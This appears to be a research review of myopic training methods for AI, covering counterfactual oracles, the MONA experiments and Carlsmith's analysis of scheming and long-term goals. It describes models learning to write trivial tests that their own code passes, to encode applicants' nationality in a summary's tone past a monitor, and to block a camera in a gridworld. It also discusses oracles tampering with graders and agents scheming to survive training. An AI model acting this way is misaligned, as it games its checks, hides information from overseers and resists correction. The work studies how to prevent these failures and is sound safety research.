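An oracle rewarded for its published predictions could do better by announcing 10.5, since the profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would be exactly right because it had changed the profit. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to do this, but its published predictions are wrong by 30%.

This kind of error matters more for some questions than for others. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a driving route that is the fastest until many people hear about it and cause a traffic jam. A counterfactual oracle would recommend that route. But its answers suit warnings, because people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once they have read them, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes. The firm wants to know how many pumps will fail if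 it does nothing, so that it can prevent the failures. The same paper describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the agent uses for planning, so people never have to throw away a real answer.

Every question also needs an automated way to check the answer, as Armstrong reminded entrants in a contest for good questions. This can be expensive. To find out whether a medical treatment works, for example, researchers must be ready to test it after an erasure, without having read the oracle's prediction. Human judgement can still play a part, because judges who never see the answer can't be swayed by it. In *Contest*, the 2019 post that announced the contest, Armstrong suggests asking which of many research teams would do best. After an erasure, people would fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and then compare their work.

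Rare erasures also make learning slow. With a 5% chance of erasure, the oracle needs about 2,000 questions to get 100 graded answers. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a forum discussion, one critic said that the zero rewards from all the other runs could mislead a learning system so badly that it never learned anything. Another commenter suggested skipping the training update after those runs, and the critic agreed that this would solve the problem with the zeros.

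In an erased run, the reward window stays open until grading, which happens after a month for the repair question and after a year for the research teams. Until then, the oracle could gain by changing the outcome or the grade, if it could do so without anyone reading its answer. In the discussion under Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine, so the oracle would still look for ways to tamper with it. Wei Dai thought the risk much smaller if the grader only compares two stored numbers. But he accepted that a model that optimizes for a good grade behaves just like one that optimizes for an accurate answer until it has a chance to tamper. The oracle therefore needs a secure seal until grading is finished, while the overnight design system needs one only until 6:00.

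An oracle can also pass on someone else's manipulation. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed asking an oracle to predict the message that people would write to their past selves a week later. The entrant noticed that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to the people who asked. If people used oracles all the time, such a message could travel back a week at a time from far in the future. Armstrong and the entrant discussed the problem and arrived at a precaution, which is to stop using oracles after an erasure until the predicted period is over. This prevents messages from being relayed over many weeks, but a hostile AI that arose within the first week could still send its message back to the people who asked.

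### How later reviews reopen the window

After the engineers have reviewed a few hundred designs, the firm has a valuable record of which ones they liked and which housings cracked. Training the system on that record would extend the reward window to the time of the last review used, even if the 6:00 scores never changed.

Developers can have a similar effect without giving any extra reward. Suppose the firm trains eight versions of the system on the 6:00 score alone, then keeps the one whose designs the engineers liked best over the following month. A version that writes more flattering covering notes has an advantage. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that choosing between saved versions of a predictor by their later errors would create pressure to steer the world. A single choice among eight creates only weak pressure, but if the firm makes eight variations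 of the winner every month, after a year it has selected one of about 69 billion possible lines of descent.

Selection can favour models that influence future episodes even when developers look only at the current one. A commenter on Dai's post imagined a simple learning rule that replaces a model with a random new one if it fails at its task and leaves it alone if it succeeds. Suppose most models fail one night in ten, so they last ten nights on average. One random model in 1,000 persuades the engineers to set easier tasks by leaving notes, and it fails only one night in 10,000. In the long run, one of these rare models will be running about half the time. It doesn't have to plan for this, because the rule replaces only models that fail.

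Christiano replied that most commonly used learning algorithms, unlike the commenter's rule, optimise reward within each episode. To check whether a new algorithm is safe in this respect, he would ask whether it is more likely to produce a policy if that policy leads to high rewards in later episodes. For the commenter's rule, the answer is clearly yes.

The firm may not control all of this selection. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists economic competition among the pressures that could lead an AI to influence the outcomes it predicts. If customers prefer the supplier whose design reports reassure them most, that supplier will grow and others will copy its system, even if no developer trains on customers' opinions.

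*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a strict rule called consequence-invariant training. A predictor may learn to forecast the future, including the effects of actions, but its developers must not use the results of its deployment in its current training run or to choose which version to keep. Under a similar rule, the pump firm could train its system on cracks in housings that people had designed, but not on cracks in housings the system had designed itself. The firm would then lose the most direct evidence of the system's mistakes as training data.

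A looser rule would let the engineers learn from a crack without changing any past score. They would leave last night's 0.8 alone and add a fatigue test to the simulation before the next night. Trial and error requires at least this kind of correction. The system would still have no reward-based reason to hide the crack, since its reward for that design is final. But the engineers can correct the simulation only for faults they notice, and training will keep rewarding designs with the faults they miss. The firm could look for missed faults by cutting open a random sample of housings every month, including ones nobody suspects.

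## What happened when models were trained without reward from later consequences?

MONA rewards each step of a task according to an overseer's approval, not according to what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in two experiments with language models and one in a gridworld. In all three, ordinary training taught the agent to exploit its reward over several steps, and MONA didn't. The researchers built the tasks so that such exploits would be available and easy to spot. The results show that MONA can prevent them, but not how much difference MONA would make to a commercial system.

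### How a later reward changes an earlier action

Suppose a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward for each of its own tests that the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it like this:

1. The model attempts the task many times, and the training software records every action and reward.
2. For each action, the software adds up the reward for that action and all later rewards in the same episode.
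3. The software adjusts the model to make actions with high totals more likely.

If easy tests lead to a high score for the program, the adding-up gives the tests credit for that score. The model doesn't have to plan this. It only has to write some easy tests by chance, and training does the rest. At step i, ordinary training favours the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr(s_T, a_T)]

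Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, T is the last step, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over what might happen next.

MONA removes everything after the first term. Before updating the model, the software splits each recorded episode into episodes of a single step, so the program's score can't affect the decision about the tests. It also adds the overseer's approval to the reward. The agent now maximises

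rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the action. The approval, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Approval replaces some of the guidance the agent loses. For example, an overseer can reward an agent immediately for reading the manual before repairing a pump, because the overseer expects this to help with the repair. In a forum post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward" and contrast it with the "foresight-via-optimization" of ordinary training. Optimisation can find a plan that works for reasons nobody understands, but with approval, the overseer rewards a step only if they think it will help.

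A MONA agent's reward window is therefore one step long. It closes after the overseer has approved the proposed step and before the later consequences arrive. The overnight design system could gain by spending its first hour on anything that raised its score at 6:00, but a MONA agent gains from preparation only if the overseer approves of the preparation itself.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through two or more steps, all of them necessary. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Writing easy tests and then a worthless program that passes them is a multi-step hack. A flattering reply takes only one step, so MONA does not prevent it.

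### Programs written to pass the model's own tests

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and a set of simple Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but it wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the fraction of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the program's. A separate set of high-quality tests, not used in training, measured whether the program worked.

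Gemini could already solve problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. This left room for training to improve its answers, though they think the instruction also subtly affected what the model tried. They ran each method ten times with exactly the same rewards.

Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did worse on separate tests. In one example, after about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was asked to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a fixed value. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Models tried easy tests under both methods, so MONA didn't do better merely because its models never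 discovered the trick.

Some invented scores show how the two methods can reach opposite results from the same rewards:

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests, after weighting | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Score for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.79 | 1.08 |

Under ordinary training, the model learns to write easy tests because they earn a reward of 1.08, while thorough tests earn 0.79. With MONA, thorough tests earn slightly more than easy ones (0.09 versus 0.08), so the model learns to write thorough tests.

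The MONA model's choice depends on that 0.01 difference. Daniel Filan raised this in a 2025 podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers. If the rater rewarded only correctness, easy tests would score just as well, and they are the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner replied that the rater probably also scored comprehensive tests slightly higher, though its instructions didn't mention them. The team hadn't tried a reward for correctness alone. He considered the rater a reasonable model of a human reviewer, who would also find ten identical tests odd.

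A rater that checks only correctness might prefer easy tests, because thorough ones are harder to get right. In one problem, the program had to capitalise the first and last letters of every word, and a MONA model wrote a test that wrongly expected "ThiS Is A TesT String". Such a rater would deduct marks for this test but not for a correct easy test repeated ten times. MONA stops the program's score from rewarding easy tests, but the overseer still has to rate good tests at least slightly higher than easy ones.

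### Loan decisions and hidden signals

In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a made-up loan application, then accepted or rejected it with access only to the summary. Another copy of the model acted as a monitor and deducted up to 1 point if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Checking whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.4 points per decision (0.7 − 0.3).

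The MONA models scored about 0.4 and the models under ordinary training scored nearly 1, although the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 for both methods. To find out how the ordinary models scored higher, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the decision they counted as correct. Only the ordinary models' scores fell sharply, so those models must have been passing on the applicant's nationality through the summary.

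They seem to have done it through tone. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When it described her as English, the summary said the same figures left "very little disposable income".

In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about these results, Farquhar warns that AI systems can learn to hide their reasoning when developers reward them both for doing a task well and for avoiding some behaviour. But in one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still avoided mentioning nationality openly and encoded it in the summary instead. The researchers think Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before training. In this case, the reward for correct decisions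 was apparently enough to produce the hidden signal without any penalty from the monitor.

The team also checked whether the model was cooperating with its later self. They gave its summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared the copy's decisions with the model's own. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the model, so the summaries would have swayed any reader. Later, the model did much better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to read its own hints. This evidence isn't conclusive by itself, because the MONA models had a similar advantage that came from learning to make better decisions from neutral summaries.

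Filan asked why the MONA models didn't learn to use nationality too. A summary might contain an accidental trace of it, and the second step would earn more reward by learning to recognise that trace. Lindner thought this might happen with stronger training. The model needs only one bit of information, Welsh or English, and one bit is much easier to pass on by accident than a long message.

The MONA models also had no reward for writing a useful summary. The researchers had expected to need one and were surprised when the method worked without it. The applications contained perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and the summaries had no length limit, so a model could repeat every fact. Lindner expects decisions would be worse if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short. Developers could then have a rater approve summaries that include all the relevant facts.

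### A camera the agent can block

The third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent moves around a small grid, usually four-by-four, that contains two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The researchers want the agent to push in one box, but if it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both into the hole.

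To produce the approval, they took a policy that already did the task as intended and calculated how much reward it could expect from each new position. Blocking the camera doesn't help that policy, so it earns no extra approval. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. In general, an agent with a horizon of M steps maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹r_(i+M−1) + A

where the r terms are immediate rewards and A is the overseer's approval at the end of the M steps. With M at 1, this is MONA. With M at 50, it covers the whole episode and becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

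With the horizon M set to 1 and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box. As M increased, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took only a few steps. When M was large enough, it almost always blocked the camera.

The researchers next added random errors to the approval. An agent with very noisy approval and a short horizon often failed to push in any box. A slightly longer horizon fixed this and could still be too short for the agent to discover the trick with the camera. Lindner described the workable range as something like five to 15 steps. The range shrank as the noise increased, because the agent had to look further ahead to make up for the errors.

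Very noisy approval can be less safe than no approval. An agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval.

The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks and PPO, a popular training algorithm. Averaged over ten runs, agents trained with ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, while those trained with MONA learned to push in one box. The researchers also started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned this behaviour in about the time a new network needed to learn the task. This shows that MONA changes which behaviour training rewards, as well as making the agent less likely to discover that it can block the camera.

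In another version, the agent had to use up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could safely look. In practice, developers will not know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

Looking further ahead doesn't always increase an agent's total reward. Lindner illustrated this with two paths, one giving rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other giving −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step takes the first path and ends up with 91. One that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. One that counts all three takes the first path again. A short-sighted agent could similarly take the first step of a hack by luck. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that a short horizon rules out longer hacks, though they think finding one by accident is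 much less dangerous than searching for it.

A horizon of several steps moves forward with each step the agent takes. Farquhar and colleagues warn that its effects are hard to predict but expect them to be milder than those of ordinary training.

The gridworld results are encouraging for approval that contains random mistakes, but people also make consistent mistakes. If an overseer always overrates the same kind of bad action, training will reinforce it. Lindner called random noise "pretty benign" and thought consistent bias might cause more trouble. He also acknowledged that the team was cheating by taking approval from a policy that already did the task, which was why they added noise.

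A fourth experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling through the size of their opening bids, but they ended up competing normally under both ordinary training and MONA. The researchers attributed this to their training setup.

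### What the approval can depend on

MONA loses its advantage if the approval depends on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines completing the task personally and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
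3. The overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer completes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and bases the approval on the result.
5. The agent completes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the result.
6. The agent completes the task in reality, and the overseer passes on the reward.

The last of these is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name. The main experiments with language models used the second method.

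The researchers tested a method similar to the fourth on the loan task. An untrained copy of Gemini made each decision from the agent's summary, and the result was used as the approval for that summary. The agent quickly learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, which led the copy to use nationality in its decisions. The agent no longer had to cooperate with its later self, but it still gained by influencing the copy.

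A forecast that is too accurate can cause the same problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary, they would correctly predict a high reward. They would have no reason to mention the model's cheating, and the overseer would approve the summary.

Filan put a similar objection to Lindner, based on a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI proposes a new structure for a company, and the overseer correctly foresees large profits but not the sketchy dealings that will produce them. MONA would then reward the first step of the scheme. An overseer who foresaw neither would have no reason to approve the proposal, and one who foresaw both would refuse.

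Lindner agreed that this could happen with a prediction market but couldn't think of good examples with a single human overseer. But the company example seems realistic enough. Managers often approve plans because they expect a profit, without following every step that leads to it.

### How much performance does MONA lose?

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's approval of each action equals the reward that an optimal agent could expect after it. But an overseer who could calculate that reward would already know how to do the task perfectly.

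A second theorem covers approval from an imperfect expert. If the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Suppose the expert's usual move leads to 5 points, and another move would lead to 7 if the expert played on from there. MONA learns the second move, even if the expert would never have thought of it. However, it misses a move that would lead to 10 points with perfect play but only 4 if the expert played on.

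As an example of what could be lost, Farquhar and colleagues point to a famous move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant, and they think it would be difficult or impossible to learn such a move with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because commentators seemed to understand the move once they had seen it. He thought some opening moves were better examples, since people see their value only after playing about ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a model of a good amateur, to see how far the program could surpass its overseer. Lindner thought this was a great idea for an experiment.

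In the coding experiment, MONA improved true performance. In the loan experiment, it reached about the best score possible without using nationality. But the researchers had chosen tasks in which hacking the reward made the real result worse. When a forum commenter asked for tests on tasks not chosen this way, one of the researchers replied that they wanted such tests too. The team had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to make ordinary multi-step training work on language models at all. How much MONA reduces performance on everyday tasks therefore remains largely unknown.

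Lindner is optimistic because judging ideas is often easier than having them. He regularly sees research proposals from students that he recognises as excellent but wouldn't have come up with himself. An agent trained on his approval might therefore become a much better researcher than he is.

A commenter suggested comparing MONA with letting an AI overseer choose the actions itself. One of the researchers responded that true performance had risen during both experiments with language models. In the loan experiment, the agent and the monitor started as the same model, so training had added something. The coding experiment is weaker evidence because the researchers had told only the agent to perform badly.

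Approval also costs money, since someone or something has to assess every step. Lindner thought this cost would probably outweigh the savings from simpler training calculations. In some experiments, though, early approval helped agents find good first steps, so they explored more efficiently.

### Hacks that remain possible

MONA agents can still hack their reward within a single step. In the coding experiment, models sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. The length penalty discouraged this because such programs were long. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, because an agent has fewer options in one step and can't first lead the overseer into an unfamiliar situation.

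This argument depends on what counts as a step. A click and a month of unsupervised research could each count as one, but an overseer would find the research much harder to judge. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For example, an agent might work on a research problem for an hour before someone assesses its approach, instead of working for a day and getting a reward for the result. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a safe step for a strongly superhuman system might have to be very short, and nobody knows how short.

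Even with a suitable step, MONA doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Each step in a series might look best to the overseer, yet the series could still lead to a harmful result. An agent might also have acquired goals that its reward never encouraged, and use one step to commit its later selves to them. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern but don't think it is inevitable.

### Computer use and long reasoning

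A forum commenter asked how MONA would work for an AI agent that operates a computer. If judges score each action without seeing its results, the agent might learn actions that impress them but achieve nothing.

Rohin Shah, one of MONA's designers, replied that occasional mistakes wouldn't make the agent useless. For example, an overseer might carelessly approve a click on "Menu" when the agent is trying to book a restaurant table. After seeing the menu, the overseer would approve going back and then clicking "Book". The agent would be somewhat inefficient, but it would still book the table. Shah also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens. That delays the cutoff until just after the first consequence.

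Shah's answer is convincing when the agent is weak and the overseer understands the task, but it doesn't cover an agent that can predict the judges' mistakes better than they can. Another contributor to the discussion admitted that a sufficiently intelligent AI might confuse human raters so thoroughly that their approval no longer indicated success. But the contributor thought people would still be easier to fool about the result of a task lasting weeks than about one step of it.

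When a model reasons at length before acting, developers often reward only its final answer, so training credits every sentence of its reasoning for that answer. Lindner suggested that strange or misleading reasoning could then be a form of multi-step reward hacking. Rewarding each step for looking good might not help if the final answer still earned reward, because the model could hide its real reasoning, as in the loan experiment.

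The same contributor described how MONA might apply to this reasoning:

1. A human rater sees a problem, an intended solution, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps.
2. Two AI debaters argue about which step is better. One might point out that a step only repeats something from 50,000 tokens earlier.
3. The rater chooses, and prefers several clear steps to one leap that is hard to follow, even if the leap is correct.
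4. A judge model learns to imitate the rater, and its scores provide the approval.

The proposer expected this to work for AI below superhuman level and for reasoning shorter than a million tokens, as long as the debaters couldn't easily mislead the rater. The proposal would make reasoning easier to follow, but it could teach a model to avoid correct ideas that are hard to explain.

Some commenters wondered whether MONA was the same as process supervision, which means giving feedback on each step of a task. The researchers agreed that people had used the term for the same idea, but it now usually means training on the sum of the scores for each step, which lets later rewards influence earlier actions. In their main experiments, MONA and ordinary training used identical feedback on each step, and only the models trained the ordinary way learned to hack it.

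### Use and later research

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widespread training method, people compare or rate a model's responses, and developers train the model on those judgements. Lindner described this as "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise one response at a time. Adopting MONA would change training more for agents that take many actions and get their reward at the end.

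When a commenter asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA for such agents, Shah declined to speculate about his employer but said developers probably didn't need it yet. By then the core team had moved on to other work, and they hoped others would continue the research on MONA.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the gridworld experiment from the published code and confirms the difference between MONA and ordinary PPO. It also adds several ways for a program to learn the approval signal, so that researchers can start comparing them. Learned approval is closer to what developers would use than approval from a policy that already does the task correctly. But the gridworld has only a few squares and one known trick. Lindner most wants to see tests with realistic language-model agents.

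## Does training on a short window produce a system that cares only about that window?

MONA removes one source of long-term goals by preventing later outcomes from reinforcing an earlier action. A model trained with it could still care about those outcomes, because training selects behaviour and different goals can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose the overnight design system has produced good housings for 300 nights. It might want a high score at 6:00 each morning, or it might want the firm's pumps to work well for decades. Either goal could lead to the same 300 designs. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the set of goals consistent with an agent's rewards in training the "training-compatible goal set". The paper assumes that the agent learns one of these goals, and proves that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where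 it has the choice.

Redwood Research describes three kinds of motive that could fit training equally well. A system might want reward or something closely tied to it, or it might want something it could achieve only by gaining influence. It might also have a mix of narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

### The incentivized episode

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such an AI needs a goal that extends beyond the period that training responds to, so Carlsmith defines where that period ends. He calls it the incentivized episode, the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for not optimising. Consequences after that span can't directly affect how training changes the model.

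His example is a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July. No update to the model could depend on anything after 1 July, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months, but it may be much shorter. If each update to the design system depends only on one night's score, its incentivized episode is about ten hours, no matter how many months the training lasts.

Carlsmith uses the term "intuitive episode" for the unit that engineers treat as an episode, such as one conversation with a user. It often matches the incentivized episode, but engineers can't assume that it does. For example, the two differ if someone treats each token that a language model predicts as a separate episode. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the processing at one token can also help predict later ones, and training encourages this.

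Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses once a day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. He reports that if engineers call each day an episode, basic policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it earns more reward, teach the agent to take the point. This happens even though agents that receive gifts earn far more, which might seem to favor giving.

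Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the agent gives on half of all days, at random. Its average reward is then 5.5, and a common version of the method reinforces an action according to how far the reward is above or below that average:

| | Gives today | Takes today |
|---|---|---|
| Received nothing | 0 (5.5 below average) | 1 (4.5 below) |
| Received a gift | 10 (4.5 above) | 11 (5.5 above) |

Giving scores 0.5 below average overall and taking scores 0.5 above, so training favours taking. A gift makes the day's reward much higher whichever action the agent chooses.

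Carlsmith wondered whether an unexpectedly good day might reinforce the habit of giving that had led to it. In the example it doesn't, because the agent chooses at random each day, so givers are no more likely than takers to have received a gift. If an agent tends to repeat its choices, givers will usually have received gifts, and comparing average rewards can attribute the effect of yesterday's choice to today's.

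### Short-sighted learners that invested in the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested several learning methods on a similar problem. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did at the previous step:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
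|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should defect because it should care only about the current reward.

With REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, the agent almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. When the population was large and replacements were frequent, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though γ was still 0 and the rewards hadn't changed.

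Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that if several steps pass between replacements, a learner that cooperates during those steps can have a higher reward at the end of them. To test this, they replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over several steps. The agents again learned to cooperate, but not when the second layer maximised reward over only one step.

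The other reason is that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated last time too. Steady cooperators get 0 and steady defectors get −0.5, so choosing the agents with the highest reward at a single step can favour cooperation.

Correlation can also mislead a single learner. The version of Q-learning used in the experiment keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs with γ at 0, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. When it switched to defecting, its first defection earned 0.5 but the next ones earned −0.5. The average for defecting then fell, and the agent went back to cooperating. In some runs, this was still happening after 50,000 steps.

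These failures occurred in an unusual setup, in which the researchers gave the agent a made-up memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and began each run as though it had just cooperated. Without that setup, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it isn't evidence that Q-learning often goes wrong.

They also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A recommender could predict clicks better by learning people's tastes or by making its audience more predictable. Under population-based training, 20 recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole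 audience.

The simulation made some change in the audience inevitable, so the important result is that population-based training increased it, but only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. At low accuracy, the training reduced the change.

One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so if one learner acts to improve its future rewards, another gets the benefit. The engineering firm could do something similar by running eight versions of its design system and sending each to a different team of engineers every night. If a version flattered one team, it would make the next night easier for the competing version sent to that team.

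Context swapping worked well in the prisoner's dilemma. It reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, although populations of ten with a replacement at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, it prevented every failure. But on the news site it didn't noticeably reduce the change in users, and it slowed learning when the researchers used it without population-based training. They think it is unsuitable there because the audiences become different from one another, and a recommender then needs to behave differently with each.

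Carlsmith thinks selecting among whole models may put much less pressure on them than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used for most of the training. In one of his examples, developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent could benefit from sacrificing earlier games to prepare for the last one, but the developers select only once, while gradient descent adjusts every agent throughout training.

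None of these learners had to plan. In the prisoner's dilemma with REINFORCE, the agent's entire policy was one number that set its probability of defecting. The experiments therefore show that the incentivized episode can be longer than engineers intend, but not whether a more capable system would develop long-term goals when its incentivized episode really is short.

### Why long-term goals might appear anyway

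Carlsmith calls a goal that extends past the incentivized episode a beyond-episode goal. Suppose developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. It might learn the goal of collecting coins within those ten minutes, or of collecting as many as possible over all time. Either goal could earn the same reward, especially if the model never has to choose between coins now and coins later.

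Goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, a goal that isn't limited to those five minutes. Similarly, some people care about what happens in a trillion years, although evolution has been running for only a few billion years and can't have selected for effects that far ahead.

The human example shows that this can happen, not that it is likely. Carlsmith notes that many people who reflect carefully on their goals still choose short-term ones. He worries that people in AI safety who care about the very distant future may too readily assume that any rational agent would too.

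A model might also learn a limit in the wrong units. In training, it may learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, which takes a few minutes. If it later works with someone who replies once a day, 100 clicks could take months. The model would have kept to its limit, but its actions could be aimed at consequences far beyond the window its developers intended.

A far-sighted goal could even earn more reward than a short-sighted one. Carlsmith suggests that a goal without a time limit might be simpler to represent, which would free some of the model's capacity for the task. Developers might also reward a model immediately for decisions that they expect to increase a company's long-term profit. If their predictions are accurate, the model that earns the most reward may be one whose goal is long-term profit.

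This possibility matters for MONA because its overseer's approval is also a forecast. Carlsmith doesn't count forecasts as extending the incentivized episode, since the feedback comes before the consequences. But a model trained on MONA's short window could still learn to care about whatever its overseer successfully foresees.

Carlsmith also considers how training could actively push a model to care about what happens after the window. Suppose a model's curiosity distracts it from its task and lowers its reward. Training could fix this by reducing the curiosity, or by making the model curious about the distant future, so that it performs well now in order to survive training and satisfy its curiosity later. The second fix works only if the model already understands how its developers train it.

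### Why they might not

Training penalises a beyond-episode goal whenever that goal lowers the model's reward. Carlsmith imagines the maths model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The letter might make an eventual solution more likely, but the model would get a low score, and training would make such letters rarer. Even thinking about the distant future takes effort that the model could have spent on its task.

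Developers can increase this pressure by giving the coin-collecting model a choice between a few coins now and many more after the ten minutes are up, then training it against choosing the later ones. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands its training. After that, a model that wants coins over all time might take the few coins now so that training doesn't change its goal.

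Short-term goals may also be easier for training to reach. Gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to improve the reward. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It is hard to see how a tiny change to his brain could make him devote himself to the distant future instead. Likewise, extending the design system's concern from 6:00 to 6:05 would give it no obvious new reason to score well. But Carlsmith is wary of this intuition, since people have also found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve through small improvements.

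A model can have short-term goals without having a concept of an episode. For example, it might care about giving an honest answer but not about what the answer leads to. Its concern would then end with the answer, even though its goal has no explicit deadline.

Carlsmith's personal judgement is that the probability of scheming is about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and was trained on varied real-world tasks with long horizons. He thinks training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk. His figure covers only models that seek power, so it isn't an estimate of how often beyond-episode goals would arise.

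The argument from penalties is convincing when caring about the future regularly lowers reward. If slanting a report lowers the design system's score from 0.8 to 0.7, training will discourage slanting. But a system that cares about next year and never gets a chance to act on that will score 0.8 every night, just like a system that cares only about 6:00. Training therefore has nothing to correct, and the two systems may behave differently only when the stakes or opportunities change.

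### What tests on language models have measured

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models care about what earns reward. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader rewarded, the model was probably trying to please the grader.

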